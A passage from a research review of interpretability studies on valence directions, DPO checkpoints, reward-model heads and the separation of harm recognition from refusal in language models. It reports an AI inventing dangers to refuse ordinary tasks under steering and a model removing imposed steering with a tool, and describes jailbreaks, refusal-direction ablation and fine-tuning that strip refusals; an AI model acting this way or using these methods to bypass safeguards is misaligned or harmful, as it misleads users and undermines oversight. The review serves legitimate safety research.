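Several controls make it hard to explain the effect without valence. Steering with random directions of the same size had much smaller effects in OLMo-2-32B. When Berg and Kaiser asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect reversed in every model that had shown it under the original question. If steering only made a zone more noticeable, the model should have picked that zone in answer to both questions.

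They also built vectors for three ordinary contrasts (indoor and outdoor, large and small, fast and slow) by the same general method. These vectors are a more demanding control than random directions. In the five models with a robust valence effect, they moved the choice less than the valence vectors did, and their effects reversed less cleanly when the steering changed sign.

The effect remained when each visit consisted only of the zone's name and an empty reply, so it doesn't depend on the model having written anything about the zones. Most models could also still repeat the earlier passages about as accurately as before, so steering didn't generally work by damaging their memory of the text. But it could still have changed how they interpreted those passages. Steering could make a model read a neutral description as pleasant, and the model could then choose as it would after reading an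 openly pleasant one.

The effect was robust in OLMo-2-32B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-14B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.1-8B, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. Qwen3-32B responded to valence only when asked what to avoid, and Gemma tended to disfavour a zone after any steering. When Berg and Kaiser combined the answers to both questions, valence had a larger effect than the strongest of 24 random directions in all seven models. The effect in Qwen3-32B and Gemma may therefore be weak or noisy rather than absent.

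Berg and Kaiser used strong steering. At full strength, the vector they added was 30% as long as a typical activation in OLMo-2-32B and 70% as long in Mistral. Weaker steering also had detectable effects in the three models where they tested it.

### Someone else's visit

The zones could become attractive because the model represents itself as having felt good there. To test this, Berg and Kaiser rewrote the text so that a person called Maya visited the zones, and steered the model during the descriptions of her visits. The model still chose for itself, and Maya's visits influenced its choice about as much as its own visits had. The ratio of the two effects was 1.08 in OLMo-2-32B, 1.01 in Qwen2.5-32B and 0.99 in Llama-3.1-8B.

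These ratios varied from about 0.6 to 1.2 with the wording of the question, but no model consistently gave more weight to its own visits. When Maya and the model visited the zones in the same conversation, the model's own visits did count somewhat more towards its own choice, and Maya's counted more towards its prediction of her choice. But steering changed the model's prediction for Sam, who had never been to either zone, at least as much as it changed the model's own choice.

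Berg and Kaiser conclude that the valence mainly becomes a property of the zone and then affects anyone's choice. This fits a general good-versus-bad direction quite well, because a learned preference for "grapefruit" would also need to attach to the word and not to a memory of choosing it. The finding gives less support to the idea that the model prefers the zone because of how it felt there, since a model that represented one zone as nicer and expected everyone to prefer nicer places would produce the same results.

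In another experiment, Berg and Kaiser gave OLMo-2-32B one tool that applied an undocumented "adjustment" and another that cleared the steering. The model cleared full-strength negative steering on about 35% of turns, compared with 4% to 5% for positive steering and about 7% for random directions. It applied positive steering no more often than a model without imposed steering used the same tool. The direction therefore affects actions as well as stated choices, but mostly when the steering is negative. Berg and Kaiser did not separate the hidden trace of the steering from the text in this experiment, so the model may have been reacting to the gloomy tone of its own replies.

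### When valence begins to affect choices

OLMo-2-32B has a released checkpoint from each stage of training: the base model, SFT, DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning. Berg and Kaiser used these to look for the stage at which valence starts to affect choices. They ran every checkpoint, with and without steering, on conversations that the final model had written under steering, keeping the text, steering vector and steered positions the same for all four. They then measured how steeply the choice margin rose with steering strength.

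The hidden trace had almost no effect on choices in the base model and a small effect after SFT. The effect grew sharply during DPO and fell slightly in the final stage. The influence of the visible text followed the same pattern.

The valence vector hardly changed between checkpoints. Berg and Kaiser built a separate vector from each checkpoint. The cosine between the base and final models' vectors was 0.995, an angle of less than 6 degrees, and between the SFT and DPO vectors it was 0.9998. Using each checkpoint's own vector gave essentially the same results. The base model therefore already distinguished pleasant passages from unpleasant ones along almost the same direction, but this made little difference to its choices.

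This is the closest test so far of whether preference training gives an existing direction a new role. It follows one direction through the preference training of a real chat model, changes activations along it at each stage, and measures the effect on a choice. Ward and colleagues similarly found that a direction from the base model affected backtracking only after reasoning training, but backtracking is not a preference. The functional welfare axis already affected the model's behaviour before maze training, so that result is better evidence that the axis existed than that training gave it a new role.

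Neither the checkpoint comparison nor the word experiment shows training moving something along an existing direction and the model then choosing it for that reason. In the checkpoint comparison, the model's choices came to depend more on valence, but steering, not training, gave the zones their valence. In the word experiment, training moved a word along the value axis, but the model's choices did not seem to depend on that axis. Training OLMo's SFT checkpoint to prefer "grapefruit" would test the hypothesis directly. If the hypothesis is right, the word should move along the valence vector, even in the user's list, and ablating that vector should weaken the preference.

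### Other effects of DPO

The base model is a poor starting point for the comparison because it has not been trained to follow instructions and may not treat the final question as a request to choose. The visible text has little influence in that model, which supports this explanation. The change from SFT to DPO is more informative because both models have learned to answer questions.

Even there, DPO may have made all the model's choices more decisive. The choice margin is a difference between log probabilities. If DPO tripled every margin, the effect of valence would also triple, even if valence mattered no more than before relative to other influences. A model that had given one zone a 60% probability would now give it about 77%. To rule this out, Berg and Kaiser would need to show that valence gained more influence than, say, the zone's name or its position in the question.

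The valence direction is not the only one that stays stable through training while its influence grows. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied a direction that separates prompts that look like tests from ordinary conversations. In two sizes of Olmo 3, the direction was nearly identical after SFT, after DPO and in the final reasoning model, with cosines of at least 0.998. But steering with it had a larger effect at each stage, measured by whether the model said it was being tested.

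Their direction changed more between the base model and SFT, with cosines of 0.72 and 0.83. This may mean valence is unusually stable, but the methods also differ. Heidari and colleagues read the last token of 16 pairs of short prompts, while Berg and Kaiser averaged over every token of 448 emotional passages, which should give a steadier estimate.

DPO may also make a model's answers more sensitive to its internal state in general. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tests whether a model can detect when researchers have added a vector for some concept, such as bread, to its activations. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms rose from −11.5 percentage points after SFT to +9.8 after DPO.

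The same study retrained the SFT checkpoint in several ways to find out why. Ordinary DPO gave a score of +14.4, SFT on only the preferred answers gave −13.5, and a shuffled version of DPO gave +0.6. Training on any single subject area produced some of the ability. The contrast between preferred and rejected answers therefore seems to matter more than their subject. If DPO makes models respond more to any unusual activation, that would look like a stronger response to valence in the zone experiment.

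This can't fully explain the zone results, because the finished OLMo model responds much more to valence than to random directions. But that difference may already have existed after SFT, and DPO may only have amplified it. Testing random directions at the earlier checkpoints, which Berg and Kaiser did not do, would help settle the question.

### One family of models

All four checkpoints come from a single training run, and each stage changed both the training method and the data. The growth during DPO could come from the DPO loss, from which answers the developers labelled as preferred, or from additional training on answering questions. Repeating the DPO stage with the same answers but randomly assigned labels would help separate these causes. A different model might acquire the same dependence during SFT or reinforcement learning, or never acquire it.

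Results from Gemma-3-27B give a reason to expect differences between models. Steering with the preference vector changes its choices between tasks very strongly, but steering with the valence vector had no robust effect on its choices between zones. The two experiments steer different text in different ways, so they don't prove that the directions are separate. But the emotional direction that gained influence during DPO in OLMo may not be the one that most influences Gemma's choices.

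## What reward models score

DPO needs no separate reward model, but when developers do train one, all of its preferences lie along one direction by construction. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) describes reward models as inferring an overall notion of "goodness" from preference data. If so, their direction might match the good-versus-bad direction formed during pretraining. It might instead mix whatever features preferred answers tend to have.

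### Building a reward model

Developers start with a pretrained language model, usually one that has already been instruction-tuned. They remove the final step that scores possible next tokens and replace it with a "head" that outputs a single number. For a prompt x and an answer y, let h be the final-layer activation at the last token. The reward is:

r(x, y) = w · h + b

This has the same form as a linear probe, with w as its direction.

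As in DPO, training uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns the two rewards into a probability that the preferred answer y⁺ beats the rejected answer y⁻:

P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The loss is −log of this probability, which is the DPO loss with r in place of the implicit reward. The difference in rewards is w · (h⁺ − h⁻). Because b cancels out, the rewards, like utilities, have no natural zero. Their scale also varies between models. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the same measure of occupational bias was 26.975 for one model and 0.002 for another, mainly because their rewards are in different units.

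Training usually changes the whole model as well as the head. It can turn w towards a direction the model already has, or change the earlier layers so that preferred answers move along w. In the second case, those layers could still use information about valence that the model had before this training, but the angle of w alone wouldn't show it.

Developers don't copy w into the language model they later train with these rewards, so even a perfect match between w and valence wouldn't show that the language model stores its own preferences along a valence direction.

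### Equal valence, different scores

A head can match valence closely and still rank answers by something else. Suppose that valence and list formatting are two perpendicular directions of length 1, and that w is 2 times the valence direction plus 1 times the formatting direction. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give an example of an answer about the benefits of exercise, written once as a sentence and once as a numbered list. Let both versions have a valence of 1.5, with a formatting value of 0 for the sentence and 1 for the list. If b is 0:

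- the sentence scores 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 0 = 3;
- the list scores 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 4;
- the predicted probability that someone prefers the list is σ(1) ≈ 0.73.

A worse list with a valence of 1.2 would score 3.4, still higher than the sentence, even though the cosine between w and the valence direction is 2/√5 ≈ 0.89.

Real training data could teach a model to give formatting this kind of weight. In 2,500 training examples that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, when only one of the two answers was structured, people chose it 65.5% of the time. For answers that are otherwise equally good, the loss would be lowest if the structured one's reward were higher by log(0.655/0.345) ≈ 0.64. This bonus is small, but it can decide between such answers. When the researchers added structure to answers while changing as little else as possible, models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time.

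People mostly liked the added structure too, so this preference isn't necessarily a mistake. Jargon and vagueness are clearer cases of error, because the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of those pairs. Across all five features studied (structure, jargon, vagueness, length and flattery), the amount of the feature correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's preferences but at −0.12 with people's.

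### Scoring every possible word

A reward model can score any text, so researchers can find the single-token answer it scores highest by testing every token in its vocabulary. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) did this for ten open reward models based on Gemma and Llama, using the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies have about 256,000 tokens for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama.

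The results suggest that the scores partly reflect valence. The smallest Gemma-based model gave high scores to "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence. Words rated more positive in two expert-compiled lists generally scored higher. However, a Llama-based model from the same developer gave many of its lowest scores to fragments of code, which are useless as answers but not especially unpleasant.

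When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher. The reward therefore depends on more than how pleasant a word is. It may measure how well the word answers the question, since "despair" is a sensible reply to this one. A good-versus-bad direction could behave this way if it depended on context, as Gilg and colleagues' preference vector does.

Christian and colleagues found that many tokens scored badly on both questions and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both, so the two rankings were not exact opposites. They suggest that value may have several dimensions in these models. But a single scale for the quality of an answer would also produce this pattern, because a code fragment, for example, is a bad answer to either question.

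Other scores are harder to explain as measures of quality. Common words tended to score higher, and for the "worst thing" question this remained true in eight of the ten models after the researchers controlled for sentiment. Some names of minority groups scored very low, and "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest" and "worst" questions. Christian and colleagues think such words may appear unusually often in the rejected answers used to train models to be harmless. If so, a low score could come from how a word was used in the training data, without the model representing the group as bad.

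On one website, people vote on which of two things they rank higher. Across more than 7,000 items, the reward models' rankings had an average correlation of only 0.29 with people's, compared with 0.55 between models. People ranked the Holocaust last, but most of the models ranked it substantially higher. If the head mainly measured valence, extreme cases like this should have been among the easiest to rank.

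### Values inherited from pretraining

Two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored answers to the "greatest thing" question differently. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "love", and the Llama-based model to versions of "freedom". *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether such differences come from the language models that reward models are built on.

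Ten reward models scored words that psychologists associate with "agency", such as success and ability, and with "communion", such as family and friendship. Across 54 versions of the question, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, and reversed when the question asked for the worst thing.

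The same pattern appeared in the probabilities that both the instruction-tuned and base language models gave these words before any reward training. The researchers also calculated the reward that would turn one language model into the other, using the same kind of log ratio as DPO's implicit reward. They weighted it by each word's probability so that words neither model was likely to produce didn't dominate. For the change from a small Gemma to a small Llama, "Freedom" had the highest reward of all tokens and, apart from a formatting mark, "Love" had the lowest. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models of different sizes.

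Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B with identical data and settings to see whether preference training removes the gap. In a run with about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then persisted. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, more data reduced the gap, and about 100,000 pairs seemed necessary to largely remove it. Even that amount did not close the gap between a Qwen-based reward model and the other two.

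This is strong evidence that a reward model's preferences depend partly on pretraining. But love and freedom are both good, so a general good-versus-bad direction can't easily explain why one model ranks love higher and another ranks freedom higher. The reward models may have inherited separate features for different values. Or the reward head may partly measure the probability the language model assigned to an answer, which would also explain why common words score well. The experiments compared scores and probabilities, not activations, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

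### Features that raise or lower scores

Developers have long known that reward models can favour long answers, but correcting this bias can create the opposite one. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on short and long versions of correct answers to school mathematics problems. An older model favoured the long versions, while several newer ones penalised them and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. All five also penalised expressions of uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

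Fein and colleagues then built directions for length, uncertainty and an answer's position in a list, and removed them from the final activation. This reduced the biases in most cases. Removing all of these directions lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The directions had therefore been changing the scores without doing much to help the models identify better answers.

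Agreement with the user was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that a reward model otherwise got right, and the models then sided with the user between 23.7% and 63.3% of the time. Ablating a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with correct suggestions or causing other problems. This fits Lu and colleagues' idea that a model's approval of a claim and its sense of what is good share an axis. But it could also come from the training data, if users' suggestions there are usually sensible and preferred answers usually accept them.

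A reward model can favour pleasant language without favouring truth. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes one that predicts whether people will give a "love" reaction to a message from the chatbot Meta AI. It was trained on a million conversations, a tenth of which had such a reaction. The model gave high scores to warm, empathetic messages, often farewells, but was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones. If warmth and truth shared most of one direction, learning to favour warmth should have helped the model more in recognising factual answers. The evidence is limited, though, because checking facts does little to help a model predict "love" reactions.

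Preference data can contain even simpler shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) looked for features that identify the preferred answers in RewardBench 2. In the safety section, an apologetic refusal was an almost perfect sign of the preferred answer, with an odds ratio of 161. A reward model could do well there by detecting apologies, without representing the requests as harmful.

### Inside the head

The closest existing measurements to the angle between a reward head and valence come from Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models. Nadaf built directions for six concepts and compared each with the head of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. The cosines were:

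| Concept | Cosine with the head |
|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 |
| Formality | 0.287 |
| Confidence | 0.261 |
| Hedging | 0.245 |

All six concepts are far above the level expected of random directions. Helpfulness, the concept nearest to "good", doesn't stand out from verbosity or formality, so at face value the reward model's head is a mixture of these concepts.

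The confidence and hedging directions both have positive cosines with the reward head, although the two concepts are near opposites and their cosines should have opposite signs. This suggests that the six directions share some other component, such as how complete or well written an answer is. Steering along the directions doesn't settle this, because the effect on the reward was about 2.9 times the cosine for every concept. The steering results therefore add almost no information beyond the cosines.

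In a second reward model, ArmoRM, no concept had a cosine above 0.08. ArmoRM combines 19 scores for different qualities, with weights that depend on the prompt, and Nadaf used the average of the scores' directions. How much preferences share a direction may therefore depend on the design of the reward model's head.

Editing the head gives more direct evidence of a mixture. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reward models on pairs containing a sound answer and a flawed one, such as a legal answer with its necessary caveats removed. The models scored the sound answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs. For each of several types of flaw, the researchers averaged the difference between the flawed and sound activations across pairs that a model had misranked. They then subtracted the head's component along the resulting directions, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

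Editing the models raised their accuracy on the targeted flaws by an average of 21.1 percentage points, with little effect on most other types. So part of the head had been rewarding flawed answers. However, the researchers subtracted more than the full component in all eight models, so the edited heads penalised the features they had previously rewarded. Some of the improvement may come from this new penalty.

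The average cosine between the original heads and these directions was 0.24. It had to be positive, because Liu and colleagues used only pairs in which the flawed answer had the higher score. When they used all the training pairs, the average was −0.05. The choice of examples can therefore create an apparent overlap with the head, which would also be a risk when measuring valence.

### Breaking a score into features

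Sparse autoencoders, another tool for looking inside a reward model, are networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. Ideally, each feature has a single meaning. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on two small Llama-based reward models, compared how active each of 16,384 features was in preferred and rejected answers, and identified 32 related to safety.

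They used these features to find the preference pairs that taught safety most strongly, reversed the labels on a small share of them, and trained new reward models. The new models became much worse at judging safety but hardly any worse at judging ordinary chat. If both skills relied entirely on one scale of good and bad, teaching the model that harmful answers were better might have damaged both. But a model could also keep using one scale and learn an exception for harmful requests.

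*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of sparse autoencoder features. One feature with a positive weight responds to ethical considerations, and another to calculations and programming. Calculations often appear in good answers to technical questions, though they aren't good in themselves. The design shows that a reward model can score answers by adding up many specific features, but ordinary reward models may not work that way.

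Features that separate high-reward from low-reward text can also be misleading. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on pieces of reasoning sorted into "good" and "bad" by the reward they had earned. Its features separated the two groups well, but mostly by whether the solution was complete.

### Measuring the angle

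No published study seems to have measured the angle between a reward head and a valence direction, though the measurement would be simple. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) finds a valence direction using about 450 sentences from nine emotion categories, by averaging the activations for each category and taking the direction along which the averages differ most. To do the same in a reward model, researchers would present the sentences as answers and record the last token's activation at the point where the head reads it. They would then compute the valence direction from these activations and calculate its cosine with the head's weight vector, w.

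They would also need control directions, such as length and formality, built in the same way. Correlating the two sets of projections over ordinary answers would show whether valence predicts the reward.

Researchers could test whether the head reuses something from pretraining by freezing a base model and training only w and b on preference pairs. The model's activations would not change, so any match between w and valence would mean that training had aligned w with a direction that already existed. Repeating the measurement after ordinary training, which changes every layer, would show whether the match grows or disappears.

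A causal test would subtract the head's component along the valence direction, as Liu and colleagues did with their directions for flaws. If the head mainly measures valence, accuracy should fall sharply on pairs about facts, safety and helpfulness, and more than when researchers remove length or formality. If accuracy falls only on pairs that differ in emotional tone, valence is one of many features that add up to the reward.

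## Refusal and the recognition of harm

A reward model reduces an answer to one score, but a chat model could represent several things about a request separately: that the request is harmful, that the model would rather not do it, and that a refusal is coming. These usually go together, because post-training teaches models to avoid harmful tasks and to refuse them. But a model may decline to describe a photo because the user forgot to attach it, carry out a dull task it would not have chosen, or answer a harmful request after a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around its safety training).

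Refusal could reuse a general good-versus-bad direction, with the model declining any request that scores low enough on it. It could also be a separate mechanism that doesn't use a judgment of good or bad, or a later step that takes such a judgment as one of its inputs.

### The refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) gave the simplest account of refusal. For each chat model, the researchers found a direction by subtracting the mean activation on harmless requests from the mean activation on harmful ones. Removing this direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal. The preference vector differs in that Gemma made nearly all its usual choices without it.

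However, the models also refused nearly all of the harmful requests, so this comparison can't show whether the direction represents harm or refusal. Researchers often assumed that it represented both.

### Telling harm from refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished the recognition of harm from refusal by looking at the models' mistakes. They read activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt. The second comes slightly later because chat software adds a few tokens to mark the end of the user's turn.

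Zhao and colleagues compared the model's mistakes with two reference groups, harmful requests that it refused and harmless ones that it accepted. They did this at the last token of the instruction and again at the last token of the prompt. Harmful requests that the model accepted resembled the refused harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but the accepted harmless ones at the end of the prompt. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern, so the earlier token seems to encode whether a request is harmful and the later one whether the model will refuse it.

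In a longer post about the work, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge another explanation for the result at the later token. The activations there might still be grouped by harm, and the model might by then have misjudged how harmful the request was. They therefore built a harmfulness direction from the earlier token and a refusal direction from the later one, and steered with each. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show what each direction represents.

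Their next test asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. The results were:

| Request | Without steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (when added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (when subtracted) | No |

Lu and colleagues' study of the Valence-Assent Axis lacked this kind of reversed question. The harmfulness direction made the model say "Certainly" about the cake, even though it makes the model decline ordinary requests. It therefore changes the model's judgment of harm and doesn't simply promote words of refusal. The refusal direction produced "No" in both cases. If it represented harm, the model should have kept saying "Certainly" about the bomb. The model's judgment may still have changed, though, because a strong push towards "No" could hide a change.

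Two other findings suggest that harm recognition can persist when refusal fails. Training models to accept harmful requests had little effect on how they represented harm. Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal while leaving the harm signal high. On jailbreaks that used persuasion, a detector based on Qwen2's harm signal was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

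The low cosine might partly reflect the two token positions. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *HARC* by also building harm and refusal directions from the model's replies. At layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, the two harm directions were similar even though they came from different parts of the conversation, and so were the two refusal directions, but harm and refusal were nearly perpendicular. At layer 12, however, all four directions were closely aligned. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that honest and sycophantic agreement separated with depth in much the same way. A model could therefore start with one signal that something is wrong and separate harm from refusal only in later layers.

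### Several directions for refusal

Models also refuse requests that aren't harmful. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built refusal directions for 11 sets of requests. Some were unsafe, but others were incomplete, needed abilities the model lacks, or treated the model as a human being. The cosine similarities between directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular.

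Steering along any of these directions nevertheless had much the same effect on how often the models refused. The refusals differed mainly in wording. The direction derived from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while some of the safety directions produced moral judgments. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control over whether the model refuses, but differ in how they make it refuse.

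The similarity partly results from strong steering. At the published strength, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the requests it should refuse, depending on the direction, and 93% to 100% of the benign ones. Rates this close to 100% can't differ much between directions. Joad and colleagues also tested weaker steering and found the same trade-off, although refusals rose more gradually for some of the non-safety directions.

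They then used sparse autoencoders to break the directions into features. A few features appeared across the different kinds of refusal, while many were specific to one or a few kinds. Another language model labelled some of the shared features as about harm in one dataset and about missing abilities in another. This counts against identifying refusal with a general good-versus-bad direction, because an incomplete question isn't morally bad. A broader idea of "this won't go well" could cover both cases, and would also fit Han and colleagues' finding that their punishment vector increased refusals.

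In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) trained directions to control refusal instead of averaging activations, and found cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions. A cone contains every weighted sum of its edges with no negative weights. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) were the edges of a two-dimensional cone, (0.6, 0.8) would also control refusal. The two edges have a cosine of 0 but affect the same behaviour, so a low cosine between two preference directions doesn't show that they have separate effects.

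Perpendicular directions can influence each other in later layers. Suppose one layer represents general harm as x and another property as y, and the next layer adds y to x. Pushing the first layer's activation along y would then raise the value of x in the next layer. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore used a stricter test of independence than perpendicularity, checking whether intervening on one direction changes the model's use of the other. They still found several independent refusal directions.

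### Different kinds of harm

The representation of harm has a general part and parts specific to each category. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built one general direction from many kinds of harmful request and a separate vector for each of 11 categories, such as fraud and privacy violation. They then subtracted each category vector's component along the general direction, which left a remainder perpendicular to it. These vectors came from pairs of prompts with a similar topic and form, such as requests for a plan to grow cannabis and a plan to grow tomatoes.

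Steering harmless requests with some of these remainders made models judge the requests harmful. The categories ranked in a similar order in all three models tested, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. Most remainders also moved later activations further towards the general harm direction than random perpendicular directions did, as in the example with x and y. Part of what looks specific to a category at one layer may therefore contribute to a general judgment of harm in later layers.

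Judgments of harm and refusals mostly rose together, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.94 within each model. In Qwen, however, the remainder for hate and harassment raised judgments of harm by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals in only 1.0% of cases, while the remainder for illegal activity raised judgments of harm by 5.1 points and caused refusals in 7.1%. With about 100 prompts, the gap in refusals is only about six replies, but the gap in judgments of harm is large. Judging a request harmful is evidently not always enough to make Qwen refuse it.

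### Disliking a request

In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Fish and Sleight (2025) gave models a way to end conversations, and many used it, often when they would not have refused the request. This suggests that a model's aversion to a request is at least partly separate from its tendency to refuse, although a model might also leave for reasons other than aversion.

The preference vector allows a more direct test, because Gilg and colleagues trained it on choices between tasks, not on refusals. Adding it raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. Subtracting it lowered compliance with benign requests from 100% to 70% and with sensitive requests from 100% to 35%. A direction for how favourable a task seems can therefore strongly influence refusal.

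The vector doesn't behave like the refusal direction, though, because Gemma can refuse when steered to either extreme. It cites invented dangers at the negative extreme and expresses disdain for the task at the positive one. Asked how willing it was on a scale of 1 to 10, it answered 0 at the negative extreme and 12 at the positive one. Refusal from disdain seems to be uncommon, and Gilg and colleagues give examples of it but no rate. But it is hard to explain if the vector only measures how likely Gemma is to refuse. Steering also left Gemma's refusal rate close to normal when it had two tasks to choose from and could avoid one by picking the other.

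The invented dangers raise the possibility that dislike affects the recognition of harm. Gilg and colleagues wrote long prompts containing an ethical problem, such as a finance chief's email tipping off a friend about an unannounced acquisition, and matching prompts with a routine detail in its place. Gemma never reported an ethical problem in the matching prompts without steering, but it did so 49% of the time when they subtracted the vector from the routine detail. When they instead subtracted it from a neutral passage of similar length elsewhere in the prompt, Gemma reported a problem 2% of the time.

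So lowering the value of a particular passage can make Gemma describe that passage as wrong. Gemma may represent the passage as harmful, in which case value affects whether it recognises harm. Or it may only be producing a reason to object, much as Lu and colleagues' models produced arguments for whichever answer steering favoured. Zhao and colleagues' question about harm could help distinguish these explanations, because a model that represents the passage as harmful should answer "Certainly", even though that word normally signals agreement.

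### Losing refusal in one area

If all refusals depended on one direction, training a model to stop refusing one kind of request should weaken the others too. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, tested this by training two models to stop refusing requests either about cybersecurity or in a category they call safety. The refusal rates that Mushtaq and colleagues report for Mistral-7B were:

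| Area | Before | After cybersecurity training | After safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67% | 6% | 10% |
| Safety | 94% | 64% | 36.6% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 94.5% | 39.5% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 99% | 96.5% |
| Privacy | 28% | 28% | 9.5% |

Cybersecurity training had a large effect on refusals about safety but almost none on refusals about bias, toxicity or privacy. Safety training had much broader effects, and lowered refusals about cybersecurity even more than refusals about safety. In Qwen, safety training reduced refusals about bias from 100% to 62% and about toxicity from 100% to 71%. These results fit neither a single mechanism for all refusals nor a separate one for each area.

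To limit the damage, Mushtaq and colleagues also trained models on examples of refusals from the other areas. After safety training with these examples, Mistral's refusals about cybersecurity returned to their original level, but those about bias reached only 56.5%. This method can therefore separate refusals in different areas to some extent, but not completely.

The spread of the damage roughly matched how similar the areas were at layer 5 before training. The cybersecurity vector was most similar to activations on safety requests, while the safety vector was similar to activations on requests of every kind. Only two areas were trained, so this is weak evidence that similarity predicts the damage. The vectors also came from requests in each area without matching harmless ones, so they may represent topic or wording as well as harm.

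Zhao and colleagues suggest that training spreads in this way because different topics share a refusal signal, while representations of harm are more specific to each topic. This would explain the effect of safety training better than the effect of cybersecurity training, which barely changed toxicity. Measuring the harmfulness direction in Mushtaq and colleagues' models would show whether they still represent a request as harmful when they no longer refuse it. A lower refusal rate doesn't show that a model has become malicious, even though Mushtaq and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

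### What post-training adds

Kissane and colleagues, cited by Joad and colleagues, found a substantial amount of refusal in base models and concluded that post-training amplifies an existing mechanism. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) measured what post-training changes in the two main parts of each layer, attention and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), across 18 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. Unlike attention, the MLP processes each token on its own.

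To measure refusal at each step, they used the logit lens to score possible next tokens. If z is a token's score, the evidence for refusal is:

log Σ exp(z) over refusal words − log Σ exp(z) over compliance words

For example, if refusal words have a total probability of 0.6 and compliance words 0.2, the evidence is log(0.6/0.2) ≈ 1.1. Weng and colleagues calculated how much each part of a layer changed this number, then subtracted the average change on harmless requests from the average change on harmful ones.

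Probes could already distinguish harmful from harmless requests in the base models, and post-training didn't make them consistently more accurate. But the MLPs' contribution to refusal on harmful requests rose in all 18 pairs. It also moved later in the network, as the median share of the positive contribution from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64%. In six models that reason before answering, harm was readable throughout the reasoning, but strong evidence for refusal didn't appear until just before the answer began.

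Weng and colleagues found support for the idea that late layers act on information from earlier ones. When they changed the output of early attention, the final evidence for refusal also changed. Restoring the later MLPs' original outputs removed much of this effect, while restoring later attention removed much less. The measure counts refusal words, so it may favour late layers, which prepare the model's output. But that bias can't easily explain why the MLPs' contribution grew with post-training, as it also did in all six pairs they tested on identical inputs.

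The evidence that base models recognise harm is less secure. In the exploratory post *harmfulness directions in olmo*, Maruyama and Pace found that directions for harm scored about 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, even in a nearly untrained copy of Olmo 3 7B. When they reworded the test requests, the scores for early checkpoints dropped to between about 0.6 and 0.8. The directions had been detecting vocabulary that a model can separate before it has learned what the words mean. Steering the finished model with directions from late in pretraining had a modest effect, but directions from after post-training worked much better.

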